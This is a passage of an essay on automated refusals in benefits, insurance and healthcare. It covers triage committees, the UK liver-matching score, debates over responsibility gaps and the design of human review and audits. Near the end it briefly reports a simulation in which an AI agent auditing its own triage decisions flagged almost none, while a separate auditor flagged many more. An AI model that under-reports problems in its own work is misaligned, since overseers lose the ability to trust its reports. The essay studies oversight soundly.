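The procedure is harder to apply to a doctor deciding alone. In *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment*, Hurst and Danis (2007) adapt it by asking doctors to reason consistently, explain their process and let others review it. They also require reciprocity, meaning that a patient should have to give up a benefit only in a closed system, where other patients would make the same sacrifice for her.

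### Five kinds of denial

Many automated denials have nothing to do with rationing. Another person's greater need justifies a refusal only if that person can receive what was refused and need is the right basis for choosing between the two. Sorting denials by reason shows that few meet both conditions.

| Reason for denial | Example | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A transplant team gives the only available liver to another patient | The other patient needs it more |
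| Unmet criteria | A benefit office refuses a claimant who can walk 200 metres | The rule is legitimate and she doesn't meet it |
| Credit risk | A lender turns down a loan applicant | Fair evidence that the applicant is unlikely to repay |
| Suspected fraud | A tax authority stops a parent's childcare benefit | Good evidence that the claim is false |
| Saving the payer money | An insurer won't pay for a useful but expensive test | The patient's coverage allows it and the saving has a good enough use |

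Livers are scarce, so if surgeons don't give one to a patient, another patient receives it. But as Rosoff points out, stopping Mr. J's dialysis wouldn't make dialysis available to anyone else. His doctors nonetheless talked as if they were choosing between patients.

**Unmet criteria.** The disability office pays everyone who qualifies, so refusing one claimant doesn't get another one paid. Parliament may have chosen the 50-metre limit because money was short, and the greater needs of others may be a good argument for that limit. But the reviewer can't use that argument to refuse a claimant who meets the test.

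A lender would turn down a bad risk even if nobody else wanted the money, and can usually lend to two good applicants at once. Nor should it choose by need, since the people who most need a loan are often the least able to repay it. When an office suspects fraud, it should refuse a false claim however much money it has, and should pay an honest parent even if other parents are poorer. It should decide on the evidence, and a high risk score is at most a reason to look for some.

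Denials that save the payer money look most like rationing under scarcity, because an insurer pays for everyone's care from limited funds. According to Witlen, Marcia Angell objected in 1993 that the United States has no closed system in which money saved on one treatment goes to a more important one. Ubel and Arnold reply that the money needn't go to health care, because other social goals matter as much. That is true, but it doesn't show that the money will go to any of those goals.

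Rand and Persad offer a better test. They argue that a payer which limits drugs must first explain how it will use the savings, and that the limits are easier to justify when the use is more valuable. A public programme that spends the savings on covering more people can nearly claim that someone else needs the money more. Cigna says its clients get the savings from PxDx, but that doesn't show that the money reaches a sicker patient. In the WISeR pilot, the share of the savings that goes to the companies plainly doesn't reach one.

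Publicity, relevant reasons and appeal apply to all five kinds of denial because they don't depend on scarcity. People need these protections whenever an institution can refuse them something important and might be mistaken or unfair. But the relevant reasons differ from one kind of denial to another. An insurer that refuses a test to save money shouldn't call it medically unnecessary, because the patient will then spend her appeal arguing about her health when the dispute is about cost.

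How much must be made public also depends on the kind of decision. A Medicaid programme should consult the public about the drugs it covers. A lender needn't do that for its cut-off score, but it still owes an applicant the true reason for a refusal. An office that published every pattern its fraud software looks for would help people cheat, but it can still tell the public what kinds of data it uses and show an accused parent the evidence against her so that she can answer it.

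Appeals are hardest to provide when the resource really is scarce. If the disability claimant wins her appeal, the office pays her and no other claimant loses anything. But if a patient successfully challenges the allocation of a liver, someone else has to go without it, and once surgeons have transplanted the liver, nobody can reallocate it. A hospital or its triage committee therefore has to hear the challenge before the operation. If it can't, an appeal can at most change the rule for later patients.

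## Separating the person who refuses from the person who cares

Doctors are supposed to put their own patients first, so it is hard to ask them to take a ventilator away from one of those patients and give it to someone else. When American hospitals feared a ventilator shortage in the spring of 2020, some states already had plans that gave this decision to a triage officer or committee with no part in treating the patients.

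### Why hospitals wanted triage committees

*The Toughest Triage* (Truog, Mitchell and Daley, 2020) estimates that there could be anywhere from 1.4 to 31 patients for each ventilator. It also describes New York's guidelines, which aimed to save the most lives. A triage officer or committee would exclude patients with conditions such as irreversible shock, rank the rest by their risk of death, and keep reassessing those on ventilators. If a patient wasn't improving, the ventilator would go to someone else.

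Doctors in intensive care often withdraw ventilators, normally because the patient or family has asked them to or because the treatment is futile. Neither reason applies to taking a ventilator from someone who wants it and might recover with it. Patients who depend completely on a ventilator usually die within minutes of losing it.

Truog and colleagues argued that a committee would let doctors and nurses remain advocates for their own patients and appeal its decisions. The committee could also treat similar cases alike. According to *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, planners in San Diego County wanted this consistency across all local hospital systems, because otherwise a patient's chances might depend on where the ambulance went. A committee would also spare bedside staff from making the kind of choices that a report from Italy said had left doctors "weeping in the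 hospital hallways."

The committee would also tell the family its decision. Truog and colleagues feared that a kind doctor would tell relatives that a ventilator would have been futile and that everything possible had been done. The neurologist gave the same false comfort by calling an unavailable scan unnecessary. In the disability office, by contrast, the reviewer never speaks to the claimant, and a telephone agent who had no part in the refusal has to explain it.

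### What the triage teams knew

Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied how this might work in Washington state. Between December 2020 and February 2021, 41 clinicians and ethicists took part in 12 simulations. Each team had at least two clinicians and someone with training or experience in medical ethics. After an hour's orientation, the teams spent 90 minutes sorting patients into five categories by their chance of surviving to discharge.

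The teams saw only a short form of medical information, without the patient's identity. They couldn't look at the patient or question the staff treating them, and the organisers didn't say how many beds or ventilators were free. These limits were meant to keep out distractions and prejudice. One ethicist noticed that her team had called its first patient "he" although nobody knew the patient's gender. An intensive-care doctor was glad not to know the number of ventilators, because it would have been hard not to keep count and save one for a younger patient who might come later.

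Others disliked working this way. "I felt pretty blind," one doctor said. Another missed looking through the window to see whether the patient looked well. An ethicist who was also a nurse objected that someone else had already decided which information was relevant, which felt like a breach of a clinician's basic duty to find out.

The teams didn't always keep to the narrow task. Some moved a patient up a category because she was pregnant, and many members chose the more hopeful category when they were unsure. This favors the patient being assessed, but another patient may lose the bed as a result. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* describes a simulation with eight Dutch teams from four hospitals. Some of these teams also added their own considerations, for example to avoid ranking people by age group.

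When a committee took over the decision, its members also took on some of the distress. Many of the 21 people whom Butler and colleagues interviewed found it hard not to feel personally responsible, even though no real patient's life depended on them. One doctor found the work easier after realising that the team only estimated survival and that allocation happened "in the next step". That separation may ease a doctor's distress, but whoever makes the allocation can say that the team's category had already settled the matter.

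As the sessions went on, the teams worked faster and talked less about who the patients might be. An emergency doctor described the later judgments as clearer, "but also colder". Another said that hospitals had deliberately chosen people for the work when they could have used a computer. But if a tired team is only matching forms to categories, it is unclear what the patient gains from having people do the work.

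### Too close to refuse, too far away to know

Norway tried leaving a similar decision with specialists who knew the patients. Nusinersen is a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that gradually weakens the muscles and, in its worst form, usually kills children before the age of two unless they get help breathing. A year's treatment cost about 300,000 euros before a secret discount. In February 2018, the public health service agreed to pay for patients under 18 who met certain criteria, and set up a national group of doctors to apply them. Treatment was supposed to stop if a child's breathing or scores on movement tests got worse.

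In the first 25 months, 66 patients received the drug, and the group didn't stop treatment for any of them. It refused one referral, mainly because of the patient's age. For *Priority setting at the clinical level* (2021), Magelssen, Rasmussen and colleagues interviewed six of the group's members. The members said that, as the patients' doctors and advocates, they were too close to them to withdraw treatment comfortably without convincing evidence of decline. Several thought they might still want an outside body, such as an ethics committee, to back a decision to stop treatment.

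This doesn't prove the group was too lenient. The drug worked better than expected, and nobody had clearly told the group to consider costs. Its members didn't know which other patients might go without because of the money spent on nusinersen. The interview was also a single group discussion, and two of the doctors in it co-wrote the paper. But the doctors had their own doubts, and one said the drug might be "an expensive placebo" for some patients.

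The doctors did learn things from being close to the patients that the test scores left out. When a child's score fell, the physiotherapist might note that the child had slept badly or had just had an operation, and the group would allow another four months. The next score was sometimes better. Parents sometimes cut a child's hours on breathing support before a test, to make it look as if the child hadn't got worse. A committee that saw only the scores could think a child was doing worse or better than they really were.

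Magelssen and colleagues consider giving the decision to a hospital's medical director or ethics committee instead. They warn that someone further from the bedside would lack the clinician's detailed knowledge of the patient. They did not measure this, but the Washington doctors who felt blind had much the same complaint.

Hospital ethics committees show one way to reduce the loss, because their members can meet the patient before advising on a refusal. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* (Magelssen and Bærøe, 2019) describes a Norwegian patient who lived at home on a ventilator with a large team of carers. The municipality wanted to move the patient to a nursing home to save money and make the staffing more stable. Committee members visited the patient and spouse at home, then met the municipality and the health workers. They advised offering care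 only in the nursing home, against the patient's wishes. Magelssen and Bærøe reasonably ask whether the couple had a real part in the argument or only got to state their concerns.

In another case, patients with lung cancer wanted to pay for a drug themselves and have a public hospital administer it while the authorities were still deciding whether to cover it. The committee advised against this because access to public care should not depend on wealth. The committee's distance from the patients did little harm here, because the question was about policy and the details of one patient's illness would not have answered it.

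These committees only advise, and the clinician or manager still decides. Magelssen and Bærøe warn that the clinician may therefore adopt a conclusion someone else reached and still be responsible for it. A badly run consultation can also put a misleading "stamp of approval" on a decision. A reviewer who signs whatever the software proposes is in a similar position to the clinician.

An insurer's medical director is as far removed from the patient as a triage committee. That distance can be a reason to trust the director's judgment, but only if the director looks at the evidence. The Washington teams complained that they had only one short form per patient, and according to the former employees, Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the file.

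### Sharing out livers by formula

A formula takes the separation further, because nobody compares the patients when the organ arrives. In 2018 Britain replaced its regional arrangements for sharing donated livers with a national scheme for adults. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes it as a way to place each organ with the patient most likely to benefit. The scheme was meant to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

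AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* explains how the scheme calculates its Transplant Benefit Score. A computer predicts how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

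The score counts only the first five years, so it can favour an older patient over a younger one who has more years to gain. Suppose that a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 40 with one, and that a man of 65 would live one year without and 15 with. She stands to gain 38 years and he 14. Over the first five years, though, she gains three years and he gains four, so he gets the liver.

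Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. The score can't be the whole explanation, because younger patients already waited longer before it was introduced in 2018. But *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score redirected livers from younger to older patients. It also reports that death rates evened out across the ages and that fewer patients died in the short term while waiting.

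The scheme did some of what its designers wanted, but young patients bore part of the harm. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions had to be made and that the system was saving lives. Both are probably true, but neither explains why the system should ignore the sixth year of a young woman's life. A good reason may be that predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

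The service has made at least one change that helps some young patients. It now gives priority to carefully selected people whose long-term liver disease has suddenly become critical. In the pilot, nearly 20 per cent still died before they could have a transplant, according to King's College Hospital. A doctor quoted by the British Liver Trust recalls young people arriving with several organs failing and very little anyone could do for them. But the change covers only this condition and doesn't correct for age, so it gives no priority to a 30-year-old whose liver is failing slowly.

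### Danaher's argument for accepting some gaps

If a liver goes to one patient and another dies, perhaps it is a good thing that no doctor had to choose. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, builds a defence of responsibility gaps on this thought. Most writers on the subject try to close such gaps or deny that they exist. He argues that we should sometimes welcome them:

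1. Some choices are tragic, because whatever a person does, they fail to do something they ought to do.
2. Making such choices is a burden on the people who make them.
3. People cope by telling themselves the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by accepting responsibility for it, and each of these has costs.
4. Handing the choice to a machine costs less than handing it to a person, but only if we don't then insist on finding a person to hold responsible.

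Danaher argues that a doctor who can save only one of two patients faces a tragic choice. Some philosophers disagree, saying that she has no duty to save both because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Others say that her duty to the patient who would gain more outweighs her duty to the other. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If you think you married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, the mistaken belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you go to Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the holiday because each patient is a different person, so saving one doesn't fulfil the doctor's duty to the other.

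He adds that the burden exists even if the tragedy is only apparent, because doctors who feel they have failed someone suffer anyway. This makes the argument easier to accept but weaker. If the problem is how the doctor feels, rest, colleagues and good counselling might relieve it without a machine.

Each way of coping has drawbacks. People who deny the tragedy stay cheerful and able to act, but they have to ignore the truth. Those who accept responsibility may become better people, or may suffer guilt and unfair blame for a choice that had no right answer. Delegation often just moves the distress to someone else. Danaher mentions the people Facebook employs to look at disturbing posts so that its users don't have to. The Washington triage teams are another example. A machine feels no distress, so he thinks delegating to it causes less suffering. But if a grieving family then blames whoever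 switched the machine on, a person bears the burden again.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the competing values. He also warns against delegating so often that people get out of practice at moral judgment. Drawing lots is just as painless as using a sophisticated machine, and Danaher agrees that it is sometimes best, but not when the claims are unequal or there are too many things to weigh, as when a health service divides money among its hospitals.

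In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt study how whole societies avoid facing such choices. They distinguish deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it. People argue about who gets it and easily forget that someone decided how much there would be. A triage committee in 2020 would have had to choose between patients partly because governments and hospitals had chosen how many ventilators to buy.

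Calabresi and Bobbitt also discuss bodies like juries, which give a verdict without reasons and then disperse, so that nobody has to say openly what a life is worth. They doubt that any such arrangement lasts, because people come to see what it hides and demand a different one. Danaher thinks it can be an advantage if a machine doesn't reveal how it weighs one value against another. Such a machine would hide the same judgments a jury does, and probably wouldn't last any longer. Doctors noticed who was losing out under the liver score, and AI Snake Oil points out that people can learn how such a system behaves without understanding its inner workings.

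### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, defend some responsibility gaps without relying on tragedy, and their main example resembles the disability office. A government must choose whether officials or an AI system will decide applications for financial aid. Both make the same kinds of mistake equally often, so some applicants will wrongly go without money either way, and they will lose just as much. If officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wronging those applicants, but no official will have done wrong if the system decides.

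They argue that this matters because being a wrongdoer is bad for a person. Wrongdoers face punishment and guilt, but they think being one is bad even if nobody ever finds out. If you heard that your daughter and another girl were in hospital because one had attacked the other, who only defended herself, you would hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker, even if you knew that nobody would ever learn the truth.

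One objection is that officials would also lose the chance to do good. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong can matter more. They compare someone who judges two job applications correctly with someone who judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If each right decision adds 10 points and each wrong one subtracts 10, both people score 20, yet most of us would rather be the first.

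The example is persuasive because it involves prejudice. A reviewer who honestly misreads a smudged figure makes a mistake but doesn't become a worse person, so replacing that reviewer with software spares them very little. Replacing a bigot achieves more, but mainly for the applicants, who would get fairer treatment. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is one reason in favour of a gap, and that other reasons may outweigh it. That seems right. But in a benefit office, the claimant's interest in having somebody to answer her will usually matter more than an official's interest in a clean record.

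### Which denials are tragic?

Very few automated denials are tragic in Danaher's sense, because few force a choice between one person's urgent need and another's. When the software misread the doctor's report, paying the claimant didn't conflict with any other value. A lender that turns down a good applicant because of a badly designed form doesn't face a tragic choice either.

Danaher could reply that public budgets are full of such conflicts, since money spent on disabled people can't go to schools. He says that many decisions about sharing scarce resources are tragic. But then Parliament makes the tragic choice when it sets the walking limit. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, and the legislators' discomfort would be an odd reason to hand the choice to a machine.

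Even when a choice is tragic, someone picked the formula for making it. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision remain fully responsible for the result. In an example that Danaher adapts from him, hospital managers let a machine divide the budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so on Di Nucci's view, using the machine does not excuse them.

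Danaher's best reply is that choosing who decides is different from deciding. Two farmers who disagree about how to split a field fairly may be right to appoint an arbitrator, and they aren't at fault if the arbitrator draws a poor line. He also questions whether anyone deserves blame for the outcome of a tragic choice, and if nobody does, the managers had no blame to escape.

This works better for blame than for answerability. If a young woman dies because a liver went to someone else under a defensible formula, it would be unjust to blame the formula's designers for her death. But unlike the farmers, who left the reasoning to the arbitrator, the designers decided that the score would count years of life, up to five, and they can explain why. Accountability for reasonableness would require them to do so in public.

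Danaher wants to go further and lift the expectation that people will take responsibility for such choices in future. That is risky when a formula stays in use for years, because somebody has to keep checking whom it leaves out. He does want open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice. He also suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate people for serious, unexpected harm without making any individual liable. Such a fund could quickly pay a wrongly refused claimant. But if the office never had to find out why it refused her, the software would go on misreading poor scans.

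## How to design review around what the reviewer can answer for

Somebody at the disability office has to find out why the software reads 20 as 200, but a reviewer with 120 cases a day has little chance to do it. The reviewer sees one file at a time, didn't choose the software and can't repair it. The office should hold reviewers responsible only for what they have the authority, information and time to do, and name someone else to be responsible for the rest.

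Engineers know the first half of this principle from *Meaningful human control* (2021), which uses automated vehicles and hiring software as examples. It argues that a person's responsibility should be "commensurate with that human's ability and authority to control the system". The moral argument for this is that blame requires control and knowledge. There is also a practical argument, since disciplining the reviewer won't improve the scans, but a manager who can buy a better scanner or switch off the software might prevent the next mistake.

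*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who is too tired to concentrate may lack the third, and one who earns a bonus for refusals may lack the fourth. The employer strongly influences all four, because it grants the authority, gives access to the files, and sets the hours and pay.

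If an office tries to exploit the principle by taking power away from its reviewers, so that they have nothing to answer for, the responsibility passes to whoever took the power away. This is why the second half of the principle matters.

Giving someone a role in name doesn't make them feel in charge. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me*, people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. An office that wants vigilant reviewers should probably take such feelings seriously, even though they don't settle who is to blame.

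The Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applies the same idea to automated decisions. In its consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the regulator says that responsibility for using an algorithm "should not lie with the assessor alone" (the assessor is the reviewer). It warns that people may blame assessors for harm caused by the algorithm's poor design or by the decision to use it. The final guidance, published in July 2025, calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override, and monitoring that includes override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft consists largely of advice and questions for organisations to ask themselves, and it offers little proof that the measures work.

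### What more time would buy

Suppose that 10 per cent of the disability office's 2,400 proposed refusals a month are wrong, and that a single reviewer checks them all, working eight hours a day. The reviewer has four minutes for each of the day's 120 cases. If each review took 20 minutes, the month's cases would take 800 hours, which would require five full-time reviewers handling 24 cases a day each.

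Suppose also that hurried review catches 20 per cent of the wrong refusals, that careful review catches 70 per cent, and that reviewers never change a correct refusal by mistake. All three assumptions are invented.

| | No reviewer | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 0 | 48 | 168 |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 240 | 192 | 72 |
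| Errors expected in an audit of 200 approved refusals | 20 | 16 | 6 |

In the column without a reviewer, the audit samples refusals that the software issued by itself.

Whoever decided to employ one reviewer instead of five, not the hurried reviewer, can answer for the 120 extra people who lose their benefit because nobody had 20 minutes for them. Careful review still lets 72 wrong refusals through. A careful reviewer may be to blame for some of these, but only where the file showed the mistake and the reviewer had a fair chance of seeing it.

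The assumption about mistaken overrides makes review look better than it is. If the five reviewers wrongly changed 2 per cent of the 2,160 correct refusals, the office would pay about 43 ineligible people a month. That is a smaller harm than leaving 43 disabled people without income, but the office would still have to count it.

### Three ways to arrange the decision

The office could let the software refuse claims without a reviewer, state this in the refusal letter, and have the head of the office answer for the results. This is more honest than hurried review, because no employee's signature makes it look as if someone considered the claim carefully. It also relies heavily on appeals to correct mistakes. If wrongly refused claimants appealed only as often as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2023, 28 of the 240 would appeal and the other 212 claims would stay refused. To match careful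 review, appeals would have to correct seven in ten wrong refusals.

Few appeal systems that wait for people to fill in a form reach that many. A stronger appeal would start with a letter giving the recorded walking distance and a phone number to ring if it is wrong, answered by someone with full power over the case. People who already had the benefit would keep it until the appeal ended. One successful appeal about a misread scan would make the office recheck every refusal that relied on a similar scan. But claimants would still be doing the office's checking for it, as they did under Robodebt. The arrangement suits a refused parking permit better than a refused income, because a driver can easily spot the mistake and loses little while the office corrects it. Data-protection law may also rule it out for some decisions.

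In a genuine review of every denial, the software still proposes a decision, but a person has the time and authority to reject it. The reviewer can then answer for a refusal that the file contradicts, but not for the 50-metre rule, a fault that shows up only across hundreds of files, or a doctor's mistake that nothing in the file reveals. Because most of the proposals will be right, reviewers will also tend to trust the software, even when the office discourages it.

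In a third arrangement, the software may approve a claim but never refuse one. It pays the clear cases and passes the others to an officer, without proposing an answer. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, adopts a rule of this kind for a model that helps divide humanitarian aid: the system may build a queue for people to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own." (Nobody has yet trained the model on real data.)

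This arrangement seems the best of the three for benefits and medical care. An officer who refuses a claim has made the decision and can give the reasons for it, with no recommendation from the software to defer to. The software's mistakes mostly cost the institution money rather than costing a claimant her income. Lending is different, because a borrower whom the software wrongly approves may end up with a debt he can't repay. The arrangement isn't cheap, either. If the software passed on the same 2,400 claims, the office would still need five people to handle them at 20 minutes per claim.

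### Who gets examined

Even if software never refuses anyone, it still determines whose claim a person will examine. The finance chief of UnitedHealth Group, an American insurer, told reporters that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes Stacie Sutter, who thinks such statements are technically true but leave out that technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she isn't neutral. But she is right that no person gets the chance to refuse a request the software approves.

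That can be unfair even when every officer is careful. Suppose the disability software can't read handwriting, so it sends the officers 100 eligible claimants whose doctors write by hand. The officers wrongly refuse five of them. Eligible claimants with typed reports face no such risk. If the doctors who write by hand mostly work in poor districts, people there will lose benefits more often, even though neither the software nor the officers used claimants' addresses.

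Being investigated can also wrong someone who is never refused anything. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, used a risk score to help choose whom to check for fraud, and DataGuidance reports that DUO selected about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. A higher score made further checks and a home visit more likely, and students with a non-European background received a higher risk factor. The Dutch regulator found that DUO had no objective justification for treating them differently. Even if an inspector correctly cleared one of these students, the student had already been through a home visit.

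The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, doesn't object to all such selection. In August 2025 it wrote to the Dutch tax authority, which uses more than 100 tools to pick out cases for attention. In the letter's explanatory note, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the regulator accepts that an ordinary light check doesn't usually affect a taxpayer significantly. This changes if the tax authority shares the list of suspects with other agencies, or if the tools keep picking the same people. The note gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and large deductions for medical costs, who might face extra checks every year.

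The regulator wants the tax authority to justify each selection criterion, check regularly for discrimination, and be able to show that the tools find more violations than random checks alone would. For 40 per cent of the tools, the criteria came from "general experience", and for nearly 15 per cent nobody had recorded where they came from. The authority had tested very few for bias. It reported human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools, but the regulator replied that it still had to establish whether that involvement was meaningful.

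To help with the selection problem, the disability office could add some randomly chosen claims to the officers' pile without marking them. Officers could no longer assume that the software had found something wrong with every file, and the office could compare the people the software picked with a random group. The regulator recommends random samples for both purposes. Sutter similarly wants insurers to publish separate approval, denial and reversal rates for requests that AI sent to a clinician and requests that it didn't.

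Such a sample reveals unfair selection but doesn't correct it, and it helps even less when there isn't enough for everyone. If an aid agency can help 1,000 households and the software puts 3,000 in a queue, the last 2,000 get nothing, even though nobody rejected them, so someone has to answer for the ranking itself. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households using mobile-phone data. In rural areas it missed 53 per cent of the households it was supposed to reach.

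### Giving the reviewer a fair chance

If the software does propose an answer, the reviewer should form a view before seeing it, for example by first entering the walking distance from the doctor's report. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, that someone who reads the machine's verdict first no longer makes mistakes independently of it, so the two checks together catch fewer errors than independent checks would.

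Some experimental evidence supports this. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, one of which asked them to decide first. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people an explanation. Participants liked them less, though, and tired reviewers might look for ways around them. Deciding first also helps less if every file is a proposed refusal, because the reviewer knows the software's answer before opening it. That is another reason to mix in claims the software would have approved.

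The reviewer needs all the evidence behind the proposed decision and a way to get more. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that reads an amount as suspiciously large because of a misplaced comma, which a person would recognise as a typing error. An address field may also be blank because the claimant's address is protected. A reviewer who sees only the words "incomplete application" can't know that, but could find out if allowed to telephone the claimant.

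An explanation of how the software reached its answer is a poor substitute for the file. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of a report by the EU's data-protection supervisor, notes that explanations don't necessarily help people recognise a case the system can't handle, and may make them rely on the system too much. The explanation "Refused because 200 metres exceeds 50 metres" is clear, but it would have led the disability reviewer to believe something false.

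Knowing disability medicine and knowing how software fails are different skills. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says overseers are typically either experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. The Dutch draft suggests pairing the two kinds when one person can't reasonably be both. The office could assign its five reviewers one specialist in the software, who would be responsible for telling them which scans to distrust.

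The other safeguards depend on a workload limit, because reviewers can't use a file they have no time to open. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in systems built on language models, notes repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads too smoothly. The Dutch regulator sensibly sets no minimum review time, because cases differ. It advises organisations to test the process with reviewers before launch and measure how long they need. The disability office could have done this in a week by timing reviewers on old medical reports.

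### Making it safe to disagree

Poland's job centres show how an office can discourage overrides while formally allowing them. According to the Dutch draft, one client adviser there recalled that a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to be free to go against the algorithm without being punished for an honest mistake, but not to be free from all consequences. This distinction is workable if the office treats agreement and disagreement alike. A reviewer who approves a refusal should have to write as much as one who changes it, since otherwise agreeing would be quicker. Managers should check a sample of both kinds of decision.

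An institution also has to be willing to accept the consequences of an override. *LAAF* lists this willingness among the things that a formal right to override can't guarantee. An insurer that praises its doctors' independence but questions each expensive approval hasn't accepted the consequences of letting them decide.

Reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on how many refusals they approve or how much money those refusals save. The case for this rests more on ordinary reasoning about incentives than on experiments with reviewers. The Dutch draft describes a hypothetical firm that assesses insurance claims and tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Claimants could suffer under that instruction even if no reviewer were greedy. Payment per case is a less obvious problem. A bonus for clearing 120 cases a day would penalise a reviewer who handled 24 properly, even if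 the bonus didn't depend on the outcomes. The rule should cover managers too, because a reviewer on a fixed salary will soon learn that a manager's bonus depends on savings.

### Finding out whether review works

The office can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, a practice the Dutch regulator calls mystery shopping. In the disability office, a reviewer would occasionally receive a file in which the report gives a distance of 20 metres but the screen shows 200. The claimant would be invented, so missing the error would harm nobody.

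Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to overlook what they seldom find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Looking for a tool in a picture isn't much like reading a medical report, but planting a few more errors might well help a reviewer who finds two or three in a day's 24 files.

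Reviewers can score well on planted errors and still miss many real ones. Suppose a quarter of the office's reports are poor scans, and reviewers miss 60 per cent of the errors on those and 20 per cent of the errors on clear scans. If the office plants errors evenly across all reports, reviewers will catch 70 per cent of them, which appears to match the rate for careful review. But the software's real errors are concentrated in the poor scans. If 180 of the 240 are in poor scans, reviewers will miss 108 of those and 12 of the other 60, or half of the total. The office would think that 72 wrong refusals were going out when the true number was 120.

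Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on planted errors. A result of 1 means the reviewers and the software fail independently. Here it is 50 divided by 30, or about 1.7, so the reviewers struggle with the same files as the software. Since reviewers can't read a smudged number by trying harder, the remedy would be better scans.

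To estimate the miss rate on real errors, the office has to audit refusals that its reviewers approved. With hurried review, 192 of 2,352 approved refusals are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 16 errors. With careful review, 72 of 2,232 are wrong, and the sample would contain about six. By chance, the first sample could easily contain anywhere from 9 to 24 errors, and the second from 2 to 11. An audit that found ten errors would therefore leave the office unsure how well its reviewers were doing, but three months of audits would probably be enough to tell.

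The audit is feasible because, at 20 minutes a file, it takes about 67 hours, less than half of one person's working month. But the auditors have to be better than the reviewers at catching errors. If they also caught only 70 per cent, they would find about 11 errors in the hurried office and four or five in the careful one, and both offices would look more accurate than they are.

Auditors should also be different people from the reviewers. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) reports a simulation in which an AI agent auditing its own work flagged well under 1 per cent of its decisions, while a separate auditor flagged between 7 and 62 per cent, depending on the policy it was checking. Some of those flags may have been wrong, and the result may not apply to human officials.

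**Records and owners.** A useful record shows what the reviewer saw, what they concluded, and which version of the software made the proposal. It should also let the reviewer note disagreement with the algorithm, as respondents proposed in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarises replies to the Dutch draft. The tax authority lacked good records. It didn't know the start date of more than 15 per cent of its selection tools, and the oldest it could date was from the mid-1990s. Nobody can ask the designers of such a tool about their reasoning without knowing who they were.

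The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring may also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The message on Polish counsellors' screens seems to have had this effect. An office should tell its reviewers what it records and why. At the first sign of trouble, it should examine the software and the workload before it examines the reviewers.

The rule itself needs a named owner. One respondent to the Dutch consultation said larger organisations should make one senior person responsible for the whole process and train managers as well as reviewers. Others warned of "policy washing", in which political choices are hidden in technology and nobody answers for them later. In the disability office, the owner would decide whether leaning on a wall counts as stopping, publish the answer, and see the audit results each month.

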